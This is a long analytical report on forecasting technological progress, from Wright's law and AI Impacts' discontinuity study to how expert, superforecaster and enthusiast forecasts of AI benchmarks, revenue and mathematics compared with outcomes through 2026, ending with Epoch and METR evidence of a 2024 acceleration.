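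Forecasts based on Wright's law differ from extrapolations over time when production speeds up. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles, which happens every three years. Costs then fall by about 7% a year. If subsidies shorten the doubling time to 18 months, Wright's law gives a decline of about 14% a year, while extrapolation over time still gives 7%. But forecasters using Wright's law have to predict production, so they will still miss the change if they don't foresee the subsidies.

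Applying the rule also involves choosing what to count. For electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, a modeller could add up production worldwide or treat each region and design separately. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices can produce very different cost projections even when the percentage decline per doubling is the same.

### Why nuclear power did not follow solar

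Nuclear and solar power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of a solar panel fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants doubled or tripled over the period they plotted. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission made optimistic estimates of the cost of nuclear power and assumed that electricity demand would keep growing at its historical rate. Utilities subsidized early orders for nuclear plants, with help from the government. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, electricity demand grew by only a few percent a year. Nuclear plants had not become cheaper as predicted, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering them.

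Trend extrapolation caused the errors in the demand forecasts but not those in the cost forecasts. Once a few years of actual construction costs were available, extrapolating them would have shown that nuclear power was not getting cheaper. Before then, a forecaster would have had to use other technologies as a reference class. Most of the obvious ones, such as chemicals and electronics, were getting cheaper, so that method would also have missed the rise in nuclear costs.

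Forecasters might have found a better reference class by looking at how the technology is built. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, and each batch gives manufacturers a chance to improve the next. Builders assemble a nuclear plant on site over many years, often to a new design and under changing safety rules. Meng and colleagues found that models forecast lower 2030 costs than experts did for modular technologies, and higher costs for less modular ones.

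Experts predict costs poorly but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each buyer has to customize it, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Those judgments may help forecast costs, and the paper describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues that turned them into ranges for future costs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors, the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers already knew how those three technologies had turned out, so the method has yet to be shown to work on new ones.

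### How often technology jumps

Random-walk forecasts allow for sudden progress based only on the size of past shocks, so they would fail if a jump fell far outside the record. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps to judge how likely they are in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 units a year. If an invention raised it to 800 five years later, 100 years of progress at the earlier rate would have come in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

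AI Impacts counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. Ten events were both large and robust, and the table shows seven of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
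| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Germany's Paris Gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

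A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these occurred in 12 of the trends, or 32%. The average trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which is roughly a 2% chance over 20 years. Though rare, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. It began with about ninety suggested discontinuities (AI Impacts methodology page, 2019). The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, which is the post's guess, the rate would be 8% of the technologies rather than 32% of the trends.

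The size of a jump also depends on how the researcher draws the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields. A ten-year jump is an improvement of about 1.4% for explosives, whose power had increased about fourfold in a thousand years, but more than a thousandfold for a technology that doubles in performance every year. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs or image recognition, but this doesn't rule out changes that would surprise someone making a two-year forecast.

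Changes in slope were more common than large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of the new ceramic superconductors and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than simply add the jump to the old trend.

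Some of the jumps were predictable. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly the whole distance. By then they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft, rather than only crossing times, could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about missiles, which have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

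### Grading old predictions

Most predictions about technology are about whether something will exist by a certain date. The best-known collection is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight technical experts to grade the predictions, and they judged about 45% accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

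The four predictions with the best grades were about cheap communications, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. Of the four with the worst grades, two were about human hibernation, one was about nuclear explosives for mining, and one was about cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true, though the wording leaves some doubt. If they had given every prediction a 92% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would have been 0.47, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

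The 45% figure is uncertain because the graders disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened. They used a scale on which 1 was a remarkable success, 2 a good prediction, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 were failures. A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. If four experts gave a prediction a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would have counted as accurate even though half of them thought it had not yet come true.

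The graders disagreed most about vague predictions, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. Vague wording can decide a study's result. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are too vague to settle. A grader who counts the vague predictions as right will report 70% accuracy, one who counts them as wrong will report 30%, and one who leaves them out will report 50%.

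Even precise predictions can be scored too generously. In 1980 a forecaster predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only 3% too high, but it overestimated the increase by about 10%. It also didn't take much skill, because population was growing by about 1.8% a year in the mid-1970s, and extending that rate gives 6.4 billion. Marking this prediction "correct" without comparing it with trend extrapolation gives the forecaster too much credit.

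In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts for ten or more years ahead, and found only a few, including a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues and a 2018 study by Kott and Perconti. Muehlhauser also commissioned Mullins's 2018 follow-up to the Fye study. The follow-up had a published plan and spreadsheets listing every forecast and how the researchers had judged it. Even so, Muehlhauser concluded that all of these studies shared many weaknesses and that it was hard to learn much from them.

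Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so the studies usually can't measure their calibration. Fye et al. and Mullins compared the forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their versions of random guessing convincing. It is also hard to tell whether the forecasters were trying to be accurate, since in most cases nobody planned to check their forecasts.

Survivorship also distorts the record, because people remember and reprint predictions that proved brilliant or absurd and forget the ordinary ones. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of such examples, with one side citing hits and the other misses. Forecasters could correct this by reviewing all their old work, but *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (Koomey, Craig and colleagues, 2003) reports that they rarely do. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected and later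 scored avoid many of these problems, because the forecasters gave probabilities for precise questions. However, those forecasts cover only nuclear weapons and borders.

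## Forecasts of AI progress, scored against what happened

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than most older predictions about technology. Since about 2021, forecasters have answered precise questions with probabilities, and many of the questions have deadlines only a few years away. A large share of them are about what score the best AI system will reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, by a given date.

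Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, and superforecasters were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best-calibrated forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

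### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of this kind began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

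By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes how accurate the forecasters were. The table shows the probabilities forecasters had given to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
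| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four questions is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. But someone who always expected spectacular progress would have scored close to zero, so these four questions alone can't show who was the better forecaster.

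The climate questions are a useful check because progress there was slower than forecasters expected. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

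Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks, but the four AI results in the table make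 up only about a tenth of the questions.

The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. That isn't surprising if most of the accuracy score comes from questions such as the price of hydrogen, which have little to do with whether AI will cause a catastrophe. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

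### An expert panel and its first results

In June 2025 the Institute started a monthly survey with many more AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

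Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compared some of the forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines figures from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) with figures from the panel's reports.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
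| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of American work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was in mathematics. FrontierMath consists of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Todd forecast that the best AI score on it would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

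The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's coding problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that there were only 15 problems, so the score is noisy. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems between them. On a set that small, a model that can solve a third of such problems will typically score between about 20% and 45%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so the forecast of 14% was still much too low.

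The forecast for AI-assisted work may be less of a miss. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey gave people a starting value of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper, so forecasters who expected 4% by the end of 2025 were predicting that the share would double. A later version of the paper implied a starting value of about 4.1%. If that figure is right and comparable with the 5.7%, the share grew by only about 40%, and the forecasters overestimated growth but started from too low a number.

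The caution that made forecasters miss the benchmark scores helped them do better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that there hasn't been one. The longer forecasts also point to gradual change. In *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued.

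The Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest description of the world in 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and turns years of research into days or weeks. The answer was 23%, a headline number that the Institute first reported as the chance experts gave the scenario of happening by 2030. But someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, so the answer is not a probability. The Institute corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers objected.

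### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters were even further off about original mathematics. The usual measure is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before AI systems began to work on them seriously.

A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top AI conferences when AI would solve a problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

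Researchers in the survey could still have given 2026 some chance, even though their median date was 2054. If they had thought a solution equally likely in each year until one came, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Giving 4% to something that happened is a bad miss, but it is only one event, and the median date makes it sound like an error of 28 years.

The panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's forecast for the end of 2027 was 7%.

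Many panel members with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match these figures, though that may be a coincidence, since each expert had different reasons. The historical rate comes from years when AI contributed nothing, so it is a poor guide to what AI would do once it could do research mathematics.

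Others had a better reason for doubt, because a Millennium problem may require new concepts, whereas an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules rather than doubts about ability. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so some people thought a result by 2027 could hardly count in time.

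Forecasters with more recent information still missed it. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who follow AI closely did much better on one-year forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, mostly its readers and social media followers. Of these, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

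| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
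| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and one was too high. The same forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, although they expected more from AI than almost anyone else.

Part of the revenue miss came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and applying that multiple to the later figure would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest is because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year rather than 3.4-fold.

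Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, has since scored ten predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of achieving each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks. By mid-August, AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad. It had probably made a simple illustrated story game good enough to sell, and had arguably achieved one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was nowhere near being able to organize a wedding, another of the ten tasks.

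Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. But if Cotra's probabilities were well calibrated, we should expect about five successes by the end of the year, so two to four by mid-August is close to the expected pace. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

#### AI 2027 and an earlier scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its authors chose the path they thought most likely, but their median dates were later because they saw more ways for progress to be slower than faster.

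Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the real pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 50%, a change that the scenario put six months away would take a year. They found an overall pace of roughly 65%, which a preliminary update in July 2026 raised to about 75%.

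The individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy around that average. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as forecast. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Todd notes that the revenue gap was much larger by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

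The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they originally published, which contained a mistake. They also scored their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative one.

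At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario put between January and December 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought calculations like this give dates that are somewhat too early, because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. But in spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it had expected over the previous few months.

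Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), described chatbots learning to write notes to themselves while reasoning and then developing into agents. It also put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nardo (2026) judges in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical claims held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not.

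#### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies gave earlier dates than almost anyone. Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five famous predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses were Musk's claim, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The one success was the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

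Todd is much less critical of company leaders and thinks they were only a little too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss. But five predictions are a tiny sample, and the Ledger chooses "the loudest", which are probably bolder than most. For planning, the size of the delay is more useful than the number of misses.

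### Why most forecasts were too low

Todd's main explanation is that forecasters extended the wrong trend. AI capabilities seem to have improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between what the old rate and the new rate would have predicted.

The panel's forecasts of task length fit this explanation well. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software tasks take human experts and finds the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting length of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which would require the length to double about every seven months, as in the old trend. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. Todd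 forecast six hours, and in October thought that was on track.

The experts expected progress to slow sharply in later years. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, although with a seven-month doubling time the 3.4 hours would become eight by about September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028. Some slowdown is plausible, as companies can't multiply their computing power forever. But a forecaster who combines the old trend with an early slowdown is making two guesses that each push the predicted date later.

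Forecasters also misread benchmark scores. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it reflects about as much underlying progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow at a steady rate. If a model solves 2% of problems and its odds double every four months, it will solve 14% after a year, 57% after two years and 91% after three. Someone who extended the first year's 12-point gain in a straight line would expect 38% after three years.

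Forecasters can also overshoot by assuming that a steep rise in benchmark scores will continue. Some people in the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench scores to rise quickly because the scores were already on the steep part of the curve, but the final score was seven points below the median forecast. Scores may level off early if some of a benchmark's problems are faulty or need a skill that models still lack.

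Reliance on base rates probably mattered most for rare achievements, such as solving a famous problem. The superforecasters' habit of expecting the status quo to continue helped on the climate questions, where they overestimated progress by less than the experts did. But this habit fails when the past cases come from before the main cause of change existed.

A lack of specialists is a weaker explanation. Some participants in the 2022 tournament complained that few people there knew much about AI, and one superforecaster said afterwards that neither group seemed to know much that was new. But the expert panel has 76 computer scientists and 76 people from the AI industry, including 20 at five leading companies, and their forecasts were similar to those of the economists and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 showed a significant difference, and chance alone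 would produce about 20. The researchers who forecast 2054 for a famous mathematics problem were also all specialists.

The AI Digest respondents were mostly less senior than the panel but forecast benchmark results more accurately, perhaps because they followed those results from month to month. General optimism about AI seems to have mattered less, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The comparison with the panel is rough because the respondents volunteered through an AI newsletter and forecast only a year ahead.

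Finally, the choice of questions may make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. Forecasting works best on clear questions, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) mentions a forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Survey designers therefore tend to ask about benchmarks. AI companies can train their systems for these tests because a program can check the answers. Cotra also notes that tasks which are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. A survey with more questions about tasks that are hard to specify, such as planning a wedding or doing household repairs, might have found forecasts that were too high.

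Forecasters also underestimated company revenue, which doesn't have this problem because customers pay for products, not test scores. So selective questions can't explain the whole pattern, though they may explain why it looks so strong on benchmarks.

### Whether good forecasters should have expected these misses

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem with AI forecasts. Even when forecasters are well calibrated, some events they considered unlikely will happen, and people talk about those more than the rest.

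This argument depends heavily on treating the questions as independent, as the 2022 tournament shows. If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. They weren't independent, because better language models raised scores on every test. If all four depended on the same advance, the superforecasters missed one improbable development rather than four, and the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result.

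The consistent direction of the errors is harder to explain. Forecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the tournament and on the panel. The first two overlap in time and both include the MATH benchmark, so they may amount to a single surprise. But the panel made its forecasts after ChatGPT, when forecasters already knew that earlier predictions had been too low. Well-calibrated forecasters should miss in both directions, and a forecaster who has been too low several times should start to correct for it.

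Superforecasters have begun to raise their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel asked how large that impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, almost twice the increase among experts, whose average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert does. But in the spring survey, superforecasters forecast that AI would complete tasks of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

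## The 2024 acceleration in measured AI capability

Many forecasts of AI progress were too low because they extended the old trend after progress had already sped up. Researchers were testing new models every few weeks when the speedup happened, so the data show when a careful forecaster could have recognized it.

### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark can follow AI progress only briefly, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combined about 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, in work that Google DeepMind researchers funded and took part in. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the model's expected score is

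1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model three units more capable scores 95%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On the published scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

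METR's time horizon uses more familiar units. The expert panel forecast the 80% success version, but researchers more often use 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fits a curve relating each model's chance of completing a software task to the time people need for it, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Researchers usually plot these figures on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line and faster doubling is a steeper one.

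### The first evidence of a break

Epoch AI looked for a break in the index using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Before that date, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year; afterwards, it rose by 15.5. By the end of 2025, the top score was about 12 points higher than it would have been at the earlier pace, almost the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. METR's trend also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

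The evidence for a break was good but not overwhelming. Epoch's 90% ranges were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. After a penalty for the extra parameters, the data favoured two lines over one by a factor of 5.7, enough to raise an initial 20% probability of a break to about 59%. Epoch had not yet tested a smooth curve, so the trend might have been steepening gradually all along.

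The estimated date is also too early to fit easily with the most popular explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, three weeks after the end of Epoch's range. Epoch's method could explain the gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet at the break. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the lines would meet before the true date. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of three points in September would move the meeting point back to April.

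### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports a more thorough test using four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed a single break at any date. The other five bent upwards smoothly: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

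A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the capabilities index, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors over the next six months. It then repeated this process, adding one observation each time, up to the latest data. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was.

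Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. AI companies have not focused on these conditions in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

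The test shows that the two-line description predicts well, but not that a forecaster in 2024 would have chosen it. Epoch drew up its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important.

Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well on each measure, and removing a single data point sometimes changed which curve ranked first. The table shows why six-month forecasts can't determine which curve is best. It gives the gain in index points for three invented curves that all start at a rate of 15 points a year.

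| Time ahead | Straight line | Pace doubles every two years | Hyperbola that reaches infinity in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 1 year | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 years | 45 | 79 | 180 |

After six months, the curves differ by only about one point, much less than the seven-point range (151.5 to 158.4) of Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the top model at the end of 2025. A forecaster could therefore be confident that progress had sped up and still have little idea how capable models would be in three years.

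### How soon a forecaster could have known

In Epoch's simulations, which had a single clean break, the index reliably revealed a twofold speedup within two to three months. Epoch says such an early warning would need enough benchmark data.

The real data in 2024 were much sparser. New records came about once every three months, so a forecaster would have had one or two new data points. Three months after the break, the faster pace had added only 1.8 index points, while Epoch's range for GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, was almost 13 points wide. Epoch had also not yet created the index. It found a break using data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break's estimated date.

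METR had already noted in March 2025 that the time horizons of models released since 2024 seemed to be on a steeper trend. The next table shows how hard it was to be sure. It projects Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024 forward with the old doubling time of seven months and a new one of four months. The estimates come from METR's original set of tasks, which it later revised.

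| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 42 min | 77 min | 56 min | 29–93 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 50 min | 103 min | 91 min | 46–163 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 72 min | 196 min | 137 min | 67–271 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 102 min | 365 min | 289 min | 109–1,225 min |

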